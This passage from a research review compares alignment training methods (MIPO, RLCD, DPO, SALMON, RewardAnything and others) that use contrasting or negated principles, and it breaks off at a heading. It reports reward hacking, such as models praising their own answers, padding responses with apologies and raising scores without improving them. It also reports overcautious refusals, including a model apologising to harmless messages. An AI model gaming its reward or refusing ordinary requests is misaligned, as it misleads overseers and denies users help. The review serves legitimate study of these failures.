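*Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* (Nam, Li and Jaques, 2026) presents a later method, Mutual Information Preference Optimization (MIPO), which still uses mutual information but drops the antithesis. In its main application, a prompt contains a request and a description of what the user likes. The model writes one response with that description and another with a random description or none. It then trains on many such pairs with DPO, with the first response in each pair marked as preferred.

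This training scores a response by its log-probability with the description minus its log-probability without it. MIPO computes both with the original model, which stays fixed. In SAMI, the model being trained also supplies the probabilities in the loss, so it can improve its score by changing them. Nam and colleagues hypothesize that the fixed version is less open to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

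They compared several methods on three sets of personalization tasks. The table gives the average win rate over the three sets, against reference responses from the datasets or from GPT-4o.

| Method | Llama 3.2, 1B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt, no training | 77% | 47% | 69% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78% | 45% | 70% |
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own mutual information | 79% | 36% | 69% |
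| SAMI | 89% | 66% | 71% |
| MIPO | 89% | 71% | 71% |

Supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred responses as MIPO, without responses to contrast them with, barely helped, so the small models' gains come mostly from the contrast. The SAMI experiments lacked this control. Reinforcement learning on the changing score made the 1.5-billion-parameter model considerably worse than no training, which fits the reward hacking hypothesis but doesn't prove it. For the 7-billion-parameter model, however, the best method combined that score with a judge's rating and reached an average of 76%.

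The contrast also adds much less for the 7-billion-parameter model. Perhaps a more capable model already makes good use of the description, so training has less to strengthen. MIPO still improved a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, though. Four stronger judges preferred its responses after training to its responses before training in 54% to 62% of comparisons.

Fixing the score does not stop the model from echoing the user's description, since phrases from the description are still more likely when it is in the prompt. One user in the samples wants answers to be thoughtful about "dietary restrictions, cultural tastes, or health-related matters", especially when discussing food. The question is why a character in a dialogue says "I'm longing for a nice salad". The trained model lists explanations under the headings "Dietary Preferences", "Cultural Tastes", "Health-Related Matters" and "Social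 Interaction", and even suggests that the character might have a cultural preference for salads. The first three headings come almost directly from the user's description, and the response applies them too literally to be much use.

Experiments with different rejected responses suggest that the two sides of a contrast can be too far apart. When Nam and colleagues used random strings of letters and digits as the rejected responses, three of the four models they tested did about as well as with no training, or worse. Such strings are so easy to distinguish from real responses that the model has little reason to learn anything about the user. Contrasts in which only the description changed usually worked better than ones that also changed the request. But the researchers warn that descriptions that are too similar may give too weak a signal to learn from. A principle and a slightly reworded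 negation could have that problem.

MIPO also improved results on tasks with no principle or user description. When the rejected response was an answer to an unrelated question, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on mathematics and multiple-choice tests rose from 37.7% to 45.3%. This makes it more plausible that some of SAMI's gains on held-out principles come from a general improvement in using the prompt.

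Other researchers have replaced the written principle with preference data. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses an InfoNCE bound on the mutual information between a response and a label that shows whether people preferred it. *InfoPO* (2025) also applies mutual information to preference data. The model can't copy a principle's wording under these methods because it never sees one, but they also cannot teach it to follow a principle that it reads.

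### ENIGMA and the wording of the negatives

Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *ENIGMA*, vary the opposing principles directly. They used nine principles based on the editorial policies of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, where they work. Their method adds a SAMI-style loss to reinforcement learning and a penalty that limits how far the model's internal representations drift. The basic reward depends only on whether the model puts its reasoning and answer in the right format, so the other parts of the method have to shape the content.

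They had a model write two sets of negative principles. The first set mostly reverses the originals in similar words. For example, "Exercise ABC editorial control" becomes "Yield editorial control to outside interests". For the second set, they told the model to write bad procedures instead of simple negations and to reuse few words from the originals. One result is "Cite anonymous social media posts as sufficient evidence without independent verification".

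Before training, Seneque and colleagues measured how strongly correct answers to 1,000 reasoning questions were associated with each set of principles. For their 1-billion-parameter model, the positive principles scored 1.40 bits, the simple reversals 0.62 bits and the procedural negatives zero. The researchers attribute the poor separation between the positive principles and the simple reversals to the simple negation and the amount of shared wording. If they are right, this kind of measure can fail to fully distinguish a principle from its opposite because the two share so many words.

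The comparison has two weaknesses. The second set differs from the first in content as well as wording, since citing an anonymous post is a much more specific fault than giving up editorial control. The questions also had little to do with journalism. A correct answer to a mathematics problem does not obviously express editorial independence, so even the high score for the positive principles probably reflects something other than compliance.

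The researchers then trained one version of the model with each set and tested both on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and TruthfulQA, which has questions that people and models may answer with common falsehoods. They also measured the bound with three principles at a time, which caps it at 1.099 nats.

| Model | Bound after training | GPQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | not reported | 13.6% | 38.1% |
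| Trained with simple reversals | 0.102 nats | 23.7% | 24.0% |
| Trained with procedural negatives | 0.094 nats | 20.5% | 50.2% |

The two trained models have nearly the same bound, yet one got much worse on TruthfulQA and the other much better. Seneque and colleagues conclude that the model that got worse learned surface correlations, and that what a model associates with its principles matters more than how strong the association is. The similar bounds support the second conclusion and are consistent with the mismatch between bounds and win rates in SAMI.

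It is much less certain that the negatives caused the difference. Both versions used the same nine positive principles, and every training prompt contained one of them. The measured bound also compares each principle only with other positive ones, and the description of the training does not explain how the negatives were used. The SAMI-style loss compares prompts that differ in their questions as well as their principles, so a model can match an answer about watermelon seeds to the right prompt from the question alone.

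The TruthfulQA score is an uncertain measure of conduct. With instructions to reason first, the better model answered "I have no comment" when asked what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. The test counts that answer as correct, but it would be no use to the ABC's audience. Without the instructions, the same model gave a useful answer, that eating the seeds is generally harmless.

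## Training on responses written under opposite instructions

During SAMI training, the model always has a principle in its prompt. RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation) uses opposite instructions only to produce example responses, and removes the instructions before training. The final model therefore learns only from whatever differs between the two sets of responses, which may not be the quality the developers intended.

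### From opposite descriptions to a reward

Yang and colleagues started with LLaMA-7B, a small base model from 2023, and about 40,000 conversations for each behavior. Each conversation stopped where the assistant should reply. They made two copies of it and added a description to the assistant's next turn, such as "ethical and moral response" in one copy and "unethical and immoral response" in the other. To sharpen the contrast, they labeled the assistant's earlier turns in each copy with the opposite of the description on the next turn.

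The model writes one response to each copy. The program marks the response written under the good description as better, without anyone checking that it is. These preference pairs train a reward model, which also starts as a copy of LLaMA-7B. In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains LLaMA-7B on conversations without descriptions, using the reward model's scores as the reward. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its original behavior.

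Some labels are wrong or meaningless because a base model does not always do what the description asks. In one sample, a user wants to vandalize a mailbox. Under the good description, the model wrote "OK then" and explained how to leave a note claiming to have done it. Under the bad description, it gave directions to the settings of an email program, but the label still marks the first response as better.

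### What matched descriptions control for

The matched wording of the descriptions removes some irrelevant differences between the responses. For example, if only the good description asked for a numbered list, the reward model could learn to reward numbered lists.

Making the opposing descriptions look more alike cannot remove features that the model itself associates with the quality, because those features are in the responses. When the descriptions mentioned politeness, the model quickly learned that opening most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry" was an easy way to raise the reward. Yang and colleagues dealt with this by deleting many of the references to politeness.

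Length is a similar problem. On helpfulness requests, the trained model's responses averaged 118 tokens, against 79 for the untrained model and about 35 for models trained with two rival methods. Longer answers are often more helpful, so the researchers presumably wanted some of this increase. However, training with a reward model that had learned only to prefer long answers would also make responses longer.

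### Comparisons with other methods

The main baseline was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the approach behind Constitutional AI. In this version, LLaMA writes two responses to the same prompt and judges which is better. The other baseline, context distillation, fine-tunes the model only on the responses written under the good description.

Human raters compared 200 pairs of responses for each entry in the table, and GPT-4 compared 1,000. The human scores run from 1 to 8, and 4.5 is a tie. The first column gives the size of the model that produced the training data. The model being trained was always LLaMA-7B.

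| Data from | RLCD against | Humans, harmlessness | Humans, helpfulness | GPT-4, harmlessness | GPT-4, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Untrained model | 5.44 | 6.52 | 83% | 91% |
| 7B | RLAIF | 5.62 | 5.88 | 85% | 85% |
| 7B | Context distillation | 4.51 | 5.73 | 70% | 90% |
| 30B | Untrained model | 5.59 | 6.42 | 79% | 81% |
| 30B | RLAIF | 4.71 | 4.51 | 60% | 48% |
| 30B | Context distillation | 4.80 | 5.72 | 65% | 75% |

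RLCD, which contrasts good responses with bad ones, clearly improved the model. But with 7B data, human raters saw almost no difference in harmlessness between RLCD and context distillation, which only imitates the good responses. The contrast helped more with helpfulness, where RLCD's responses were also far longer.

In another test, Yang and colleagues used the good description to generate both of RLAIF's responses. GPT-4 still preferred RLCD's results in 81% of harmlessness comparisons and 90% of helpfulness comparisons. The good description alone therefore did not make RLAIF competitive with RLCD.

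The researchers also kept RLCD's response pairs but had LLaMA relabel them as a judge. With the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the version with the original prompt-based labels in 86% of comparisons on both harmlessness and helpfulness. With the 30B model, it preferred that version in 55% of comparisons on harmlessness, 47% on helpfulness, and 36% on story outlines. LLaMA-7B was evidently better at writing contrasting responses than at telling them apart, and that gap had mostly closed in the larger model. Today's much stronger models should be better judges still, which removes one of the main reasons for labeling by prompt.

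### A reward model that barely agrees with people

Yang and colleagues tested the reward models on 2,000 human-labeled preference examples from Anthropic. The table shows how often each model ranked the response that humans preferred higher. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, 7B data | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| RLCD, 7B data | 52.4% | 64.4% |
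| RLAIF, 30B data | 45.7% | 66.2% |
| RLCD, 30B data | 55.9% | 66.7% |

RLAIF's 35.6% is worse than guessing. One explanation Yang and colleagues offer is that a small judge asked which response is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and choose the worse one. That would be the kind of word-spotting that contrast pairs are supposed to train away.

RLCD's 52.4% is harder to reconcile with its good final results. Its training labels were poor. A separate reward model trained on human preferences agreed with only 54% of RLCD's harmlessness labels from the 7B model and 60% of those from the 30B model. Yang and colleagues analyzed a simplified case in which the harmlessness of responses follows a bell curve under each description. If the two curves were three standard deviations apart, about 98% of the labels would be correct. If only 54% were correct, the gap would be about 0.14 standard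 deviations. The real gap is probably larger, since the model that checked the labels makes mistakes too, but the descriptions seem to have changed harmlessness much less than their wording suggests.

Many weak labels can still add up to a useful signal. Agreement with a fixed set of human labels is also a poor guide to how much a reward model will improve the model trained with it. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with each of several reward models and measured the improvement after one pass through the data. A reward model's accuracy on response pairs from an outside dataset correlated at −0.51 with the improvement, while the spread of its scores for the trained model's own likely responses correlated at 0.83. When the scores are nearly equal, reinforcement learning gets little signal from them, even if the ranking is perfect.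 RLCD's reward model learned from LLaMA's own responses, so it may have ranked those better than it ranked the human-labeled pairs.

It may also have learned mainly to reward apologetic refusals, which is narrower than harmlessness. In conversations full of offensive requests, that would produce many responses that people and GPT-4 consider harmless. But it would help little in choosing between two polite responses, so agreement with human labels would be close to chance. The trained model's repetitive harmlessness responses fit this explanation. Only 66% of the three-word sequences in a sample were distinct, compared with 95% for the untrained model, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to repeated wording in refusals.

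High agreement would not have ruled out such a shortcut. A version of RLAIF whose judge saw worked examples reached 57.0% agreement on harmlessness, slightly higher than RLCD. The model trained with it answered almost everything with a vague apology, even when a user only mentioned having just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta. A better check would compare the reward model's scores for a blunt refusal and for an apology followed by harmful instructions.

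### The DPO loss

DPO, the training method that MIPO uses, needs no separate reward model. For a request x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is:

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ is the probability under a fixed copy from before training. Each inner logarithm is a log-ratio, which is positive if the response has become more likely and negative if less likely. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts.

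The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. With β at 0.5, three possible states of the model look like this:

| State | Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | Difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Preferred response more likely | +1 | −2 | 3 | 0.201 |
| Preferred response less likely | −1 | −4 | 3 | 0.201 |

In the last row, the preferred response has lost 63% of its probability, yet the loss is just as low as in the row above. Suppose the two responses each began with a probability of 0.4 and all other responses shared the remaining 0.2. In the last row, the preferred response would then have 0.147, the rejected one 0.007, and the others about 0.85 in total. The loss does not depend on the quality of those other responses.

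RLCD's reinforcement learning gives some protection against this. If the model started to produce terrible responses, the reward model could score them, whereas DPO in its basic form trains only on the two responses in each pair.

### Preferring "No" over "Never"

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it "likelihood displacement" when the probability of preferred responses falls while the loss improves. They produced it with one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When DPO trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the words that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

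The cause lies in the vectors that a model uses to score possible next tokens. DPO pushes the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. In a simplified example, vectors have two coordinates, one for how negative an answer is and one for how emphatic. "No" is at (1, 0), "Never" at (2, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the push is (−1, −1), toward answers that are less negative and less emphatic. It changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +1. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. Real models have far more coordinates, and training changes the token vectors too, but the same cancellation can occur when two answers share a meaning, because subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share.

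The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct solely to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to each request. The researchers marked refusals as better than compliance and used a reward model to break ties. Both models were already fairly cautious, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. After training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

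The researchers' remedy was to remove pairs that the model represents too similarly. They measured this with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

S⁺ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred response, and S⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after an adjustment for length, prevented the drop and made the models refuse more often than before. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred response, also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less.

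Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, so word overlap seems to be a poor warning sign. Two responses that share most of their words can still be a safe pair if the model represents them differently, and a pair of refusals can be dangerous even when their wording differs.

### Findings since 2024

Later work confirms that displacement is common and persistent. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that, over four passes through the data, 99.63% of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first pass kept losing probability in every later one. A modified loss, which pulls a response back toward its original probability more strongly as that probability falls, cut this share to 4.21%.

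*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO shifts probability from nearly every response to the one that was already most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found this pattern in a small model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. If the most likely response is harmful, training the model against a rejected alternative could make the harmful response more common.

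The causes of the joint decline are still in dispute. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* derives the DPO loss from a lower bound on mutual information, which relates it to SAMI's loss, and attributes the decline partly to tokens that the two responses share. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the edit-distance result. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups blame similar responses but measure similarity in different ways. It also points out that displacement is especially harmful in mathematics, where few responses are correct. By the same reasoning, displacement should be less harmful when many different responses satisfy a principle.

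A supervised fine-tuning term now looks like a reasonable safeguard. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used one and found that it largely suppressed the decline, though the experiment included no run without the term. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. Displacement is often harmless in practice, so fixing it does not necessarily produce a better model.

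Another weakness of DPO bears more directly on whether training teaches the norm or the wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. They compared the DPO log-ratio with a conventional reward model, which computes a score from its internal representation of the whole response. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrased responses, the conventional reward model was still 100% accurate, but the log-ratio was only about 2% accurate.

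A score of 2% means the log-ratio ranked nearly all the paraphrases backward. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making the exact words of a preferred response more likely can make their synonyms less likely. Similarly, making the words of a rejected response less likely can make their synonyms more likely. This is an extreme case because there were only eight training responses. In larger experiments, the log-ratio was still less reliable on paraphrased or translated responses, but it did as well or better when the subject changed, such as from general chat to mathematics or code.

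The same preference pairs can therefore teach something closer to the norm or closer to the wording, depending on the training algorithm. RLCD's separate reward model may be an advantage here, although Yang and colleagues did not test it on paraphrases.

### Banning a subject by name

In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a model to obey a negated instruction, which was to avoid whatever subject its prompt rules out. They called this subject the "pink elephant", after the difficulty of not thinking of one when told not to. For example, a chatbot for British universities might be told to discuss those and not American ones. Unlike in RLCD, the instruction stays in the prompt in Direct Principle Feedback.

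To build the data, GPT-4 proposed about 2,500 pairs of related subjects, such as Nike and Adidas. Another model wrote conversations in which the assistant's last reply mentions the forbidden subject. That model then criticized the reply and rewrote it without the mention. The revision became the preferred response and the original became the rejected one, so the method needs no judge to rank them. Both replies come from the same model and the same conversation, which removes many irrelevant differences between them.

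The researchers trained two OpenHermes models on these pairs and tested them on subjects that did not appear in training. The table shows how often each model mentioned the forbidden subject.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B after training | 34% | 15% |
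| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before training, the ban had no useful effect on OpenHermes. After training, it cut mentions by about half, while the rate without the ban stayed the same. The models had learned to use the prompt rather than simply avoid certain names, and the skill transferred to new subjects. This is better evidence of a general rule than RLCD provides.

Every training prompt prohibited one subject and recommended another, so success is not evidence that the models understood "not". A model could succeed by talking about the recommended subject, or by avoiding whatever name appeared in the position of the forbidden one. Swapping the two names would not distinguish these strategies from understanding, but removing the "not" would, because a model that understood the changed sentence should treat both subjects as allowed. Castricato and colleagues leave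 open whether the training works for a whole category of subjects or for two bans at once.

The measure is stricter than an ordinary reading of the ban. GPT-4 checked for any direct or indirect mention, so it would probably count "I can't answer questions about American universities" as a failure, even though the paper's illustration shows a nearly identical sentence as a good reply. Some of the remaining 15% to 17% may be such polite refusals.

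### Responses that almost follow the instruction

*Evolutionary Contrastive Distillation for Language Model Alignment* (Katz-Samuels, Li and colleagues, 2024) creates rejected responses by changing the instruction slightly. A model answers "Give me 3 examples of sports" with "Hockey, basketball, football". The method then adds a requirement to list them in alphabetical order, and the model answers "Basketball, football, hockey". Under the new instruction, the second answer is right and the first is a near miss. Both contain the same words, so a model cannot identify the better answer by the presence of a particular word.

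The method draws on 22 kinds of change, covering content, style, format, reasoning and the choice of task. The researchers compared it with RLAIF and RLCD. They used Claude 2 to produce all the data and started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. IFEval tests requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum word count, while GPT-4 grades the other two tests.

| Training pairs | IFEval, strict | FollowBench, all requirements met | InfoBench |
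|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 49.7% | 82.2% |
| RLAIF | 35.9% | 56.0% | 81.1% |
| RLCD | 45.3% | 50.7% | 81.3% |
| Evolutionary Contrastive Distillation | 58.4% | 57.0% | 80.8% |

The gain is large on IFEval but absent on InfoBench, and RLAIF does nearly as well on FollowBench. The method seems most useful for explicit requirements that a response either meets or misses.

RLCD made little difference here because Claude 2 often didn't produce a bad response when the researchers asked for one. It either gave an answer just as helpful as the good one or refused. RLCD needs a model that will follow a description of a bad response, and a base model does this more readily than one with safety training. Evolutionary Contrastive Distillation avoids this problem because both of its answers are real attempts to follow an instruction.

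The improvement depended on the rejected responses. Fine-tuning on the better responses alone left the strict IFEval score at 44.5%. DPO on the same data plus a general preference dataset, which had not helped by itself, raised the score to 52.9%. This also shows that DPO can work when the two responses in a pair are very similar. Here one response meets a requirement that the other misses, whereas in most pairs in the refusal experiment both responses did the same thing.

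These pairs still mainly teach the model to follow a requirement when it appears, not that it may stop when the requirement is removed. The alphabetical list is correct under the new instruction, but it is also correct under the old one, which did not specify an order. Katz-Samuels and colleagues could teach the model when to stop by also pairing the same two lists with an instruction that makes the other list the right one, such as "put hockey first".

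## Reward models and judges given a principle or its negation

RLCD's reward model isn't given the descriptions used to generate its training pairs, so it learns one fixed standard for a good response. SALMON's reward model takes a list of principles as input with each response, and its score should change when the list does. Developers can therefore reword or negate a principle and check whether the score still matches it.

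### How SALMON produces its labels

Sun and colleagues started with LLaMA-2-70b, which they had already fine-tuned as an assistant. For each of about 9,800 prompts, the model wrote two responses, A and B. The same model then judged the pair under each of ten principles. The score for a principle was the log-probability of choosing A minus that of choosing B. The researchers averaged each score over both orders of the responses, since models often choose a response because of its position.

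To make a training example for the reward model, a program draws some of the ten principles at random and replaces some of those with their negative versions, which reverses the sign of their scores. The program then finds the principle on which the two responses' scores differ most and labels the response that scores higher on it as better.

The paper's example uses the principles Concise, Ethical and Specific and negates only Ethical, but the same rule also labels the other cases. The table shows A's lead on each principle after applying any negation, so a positive number favors A.

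| Negated principle | Concise | Ethical | Specific | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | −2 | +1 | B |
| Concise | −1 | −2 | +1 | B |
| Ethical | +1 | +2 | +1 | A |
| Specific | +1 | −2 | −1 | B |

The label flips only when the program negates Ethical. A reward model that ignores the negation gets that case wrong, so training penalizes the error. Negating Concise or Specific changes the text but not the label, so a model that ignores the negation can still predict the label correctly. With three principles per example, a negated principle decides the label only about a third of the time.

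The reward model also has to infer how much each principle matters. Its prompt describes a good response as one that meets all the criteria, but the label depends only on the criterion that separates the two responses most.

### A new ban on self-praise

During reinforcement learning, the assistant learned to raise its score without improving its answers. It gave general advice instead of solutions, praised its own responses, and added unnecessary lessons after solving a problem. Sun and colleagues wrote a new principle against each behavior and gave the principles to the reward model without retraining it. They report that all three worked well, but they directly tested only the one against self-praise.

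That test used pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with an added passage that included the words "It is helpful, natural, accurate, and safe". The table shows how often each model chose the response that people preferred. The scores far below 50% imply that the passage was added to the response people had rejected. The ordinary reward model was trained on human preferences and a Stanford dataset, without principles.

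| Model | Harmlessness pairs | Helpfulness pairs | Helpfulness pairs with self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 70.3% | 71.8% | 56.3% |
| SALMON, harmlessness principles | 71.2% | 59.2% | 15.0% |
| SALMON, helpfulness principles | 64.1% | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| SALMON, ban on self-comment | 66.9% | 69.8% | 89.8% |
| Assistant as judge, asked which is more helpful | 44.2% | 68.4% | 20.0% |

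The principles affect the scores. Switching from helpfulness to harmlessness principles made the same reward model 7 points more accurate on harmlessness and 13 points less accurate on helpfulness.

But without the ban, SALMON's reward model was much easier to fool than the ordinary one. One possible reason is that the added passage uses words from the principles, such as "natural", "accurate" and "specific", and the reward model had learned to look for whatever the principles mention. Another is that the weakness came from the labels it was trained on, since the assistant that produced them scored only 20.0% on the same test.

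Adding the ban on self-praise raised the reward model's accuracy from 17.3% to 89.8%, which is good evidence that it can follow a prohibition it did not see in training. But if it had ignored the praise, its accuracy would have been about 70%, as it was on the same pairs without self-praise. It evidently counted the praise heavily against a response, which raised its accuracy because the praise was always in the worse response. Adding the self-praise to the better response, or to both, would show whether the reward model can penalize it and still judge the rest of the answer.

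Sun and colleagues credit the negated principles with teaching the reward model to understand prohibitions. They don't report a version trained without those principles, so this remains a hypothesis. A 70-billion-parameter model may have already understood "The AI should avoid commenting its own response" from pretraining. The reward model had also seen similar wording in training, since the negated Ethical principle begins "The AI should avoid producing content". It could have learned that "avoid" reverses the preference for whatever follows it. That rule would be fairly general, but it might not help with "let the answer speak for itself", which expresses much the same ban without a negative word.

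### Principles that the reward model has not seen

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, point out that the SALMON team did not release its reward model or synthetic training data, which makes such questions hard to answer. They built their own reward model from Qwen3-8B and tested it on many more principles. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, used 150 for training and kept 50 for their benchmark, RABench. Four strong models judged responses under each principle, a program combined their judgments into one ranking, and two people checked each ranking in the benchmark.

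The reward model reads a principle and a group of responses, writes its reasoning, and then scores and ranks the responses. Reinforcement learning rewards it for matching the combined ranking. The table shows how often each version ranked two responses correctly under the held-out principles.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 71.3% |
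| Trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 62.3% |
| No written reasoning during the test | 73.9% |

A model without access to the principles still got 67.4% right, compared with 50% for guessing, probably because a good response tends to do well under many principles. RewardAnything's score of 81.9% therefore overstates how well it follows principles, but the gap of 14.5 points is substantial. From Yu and colleagues' description, RewardAnything achieved this without training on negated versions of its principles. Such contrast pairs are evidently not necessary for following new principles, although RABench does not test prohibitions separately.

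Supervised fine-tuning on the same data made the model worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model memorized the training examples, and they compare the fine-tuned version to SALMON. The comparison is loose, because SALMON's reward model outputs a single number, while their model writes out an evaluation.

Another experiment gives better evidence that RewardAnything responds to a principle's meaning as well as its wording. Yu and colleagues used difficult pairs from an existing benchmark, RM-Bench, in which one response is short and correct and the other is long, well formatted and incorrect. The model was 82.5% accurate when the principle was to consider only correctness and ignore length, 81.6% accurate when length could only break ties, and notably less accurate when correctness and length counted equally. All three principles mention both correctness and length, so a model that only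 detected those words should treat the principles alike.

The principle "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" alone sometimes did worse than "Good responses are preferred", and principles that put correctness first worked best. Yu and colleagues think that naming two goals without ranking them confuses the model. Preferring the incorrect response may also be a reasonable reading of the first principle, since in these pairs it is the detailed one.

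### Positive and negative framing

If negated principles are harder for models to apply, developers could state what a response should do instead of what it should avoid. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the two framings across 185 principles from AI constitutions, public consultations and psychology. They put every principle in the form "Choose the response that ...", and two of the researchers labeled each one as positive or negative.

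Under each principle, Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, then chose between two responses in each of 1,800 conversations, making 333,000 choices in all. Its choices matched people's 57.8% of the time on average, not much better than chance.

The model's odds of agreeing, meaning the chance that it agreed divided by the chance that it disagreed, were 1.27 times as high with positive framing (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 1.32). Around the average, this odds ratio corresponds roughly to a rise from 55% agreement to 61%.

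The difference may have little to do with negation. Kyrychenko and colleagues illustrate framing with "most reliable" and "least unreliable", but the principles they compare cover different subjects. The lowest agreement, just above 51%, came from principles named No User Relationship, Medical Advisory Caution and No Financial Advice. In most conversations neither response gives financial advice, so even a judge that understood the ban perfectly would have no reason to prefer either one and would choose almost at random.

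Irrelevance cannot be the whole explanation, because a principle about prioritizing loved ones reached 62.2%. Perhaps a vague, kindly principle still lets the judge pick the generally better response, while a specific ban focuses it on something irrelevant. Either way, the odds ratio does not show that judges misread "not".

Kyrychenko and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on about 11,000 conversations about harmlessness, one using all 58 principles from an Anthropic constitution and the other using 15 of them. Llama-3-8B compared each model's responses with its responses before this training, one principle at a time. The table shows some win rates for the 58-principle version.

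| Principle | Framing | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Aggression | negative | 62.7% |
| Medical Advisory Caution | negative | 62.0% |
| Triple H | positive | 57.7% |
| Friendly Response | positive | 25.7% |
| Humanity First | positive | 24.7% |
| Ethical Sensitivity | negative | 23.3% |
| Average of all 58 | mixed | 45.5% |

The pattern is now mostly reversed. Eight of the ten principles with the highest win rates are negative, and eight of the ten with the lowest are positive, though the principle with the very lowest, Ethical Sensitivity, is negative. However, four of the eight successful negative principles concern cultural sensitivity, so they are not independent examples. On average, the fine-tuned model also lost slightly more comparisons than it won, at least according to this weak judge.

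The two results are compatible because the first measures whether a principle helps a judge find the response that people prefer, while the second measures whether training made responses comply better with the principle. For example, a ban on medical advice may be easy to obey but useless to a judge choosing between two recipes.

Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that clear, specific rules are easier for models than abstract ones such as benefiting humanity. The negative principles in their data tend to be the specific ones, so specificity could account for the pattern even if negation has no effect of its own. Greater caution could also produce the pattern, since a guarded reply is rarely aggressive but may not seem friendly. But caution cannot be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned models did better than the original on a test of exaggerated safety.

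### The argument for negative constraints

Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that negative constraints are a better basis for alignment than positive preferences, but presents no new experiments. Cheng holds that what makes one response better than another depends on the user, the purpose and many interacting qualities, so no finite list of examples can capture it. A model trained on such preferences may instead learn a surface correlate, such as agreeing with the user. By contrast, a judge can check errors and safety violations individually, and Cheng argues that each new ban rules out more responses until almost anything left is acceptable.

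Cheng supports this with methods that learn mainly from bad examples. One of them, which only penalized wrong answers to mathematics problems, matched standard reinforcement learning. But this evidence is about negative feedback rather than negative wording, since a model can learn from a penalty without reading a sentence that contains "not".

It's also doubtful that the benefits Cheng describes come from negation. A rule helps the judge by naming something concrete. In deontic logic, a duty to mention side effects is the same rule as a ban on omitting them, so a judge that can check one can check the other. Rewriting "benefit humanity" as "do not fail to benefit humanity" makes it no easier to apply.

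Bans can also conflict with each other, contrary to Cheng's claim. For example, "Do not reveal personal information" and "do not withhold relevant facts" conflict when a user asks where someone lives. A long list of bans can also make a bare refusal the safest response. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive preferences, and recommends negative constraints mainly for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. This narrower proposal is more plausible, but the results from C3AI support it only weakly because they do not separate the effect of negative framing from that of specificity.

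A fairer test would word each norm positively and negatively, such as "mention the side effects" and "do not leave out the side effects", and include both specific and abstract norms. If models handled the specific norms better in both wordings, framing would matter little.

### Rubric rewards for claims and names

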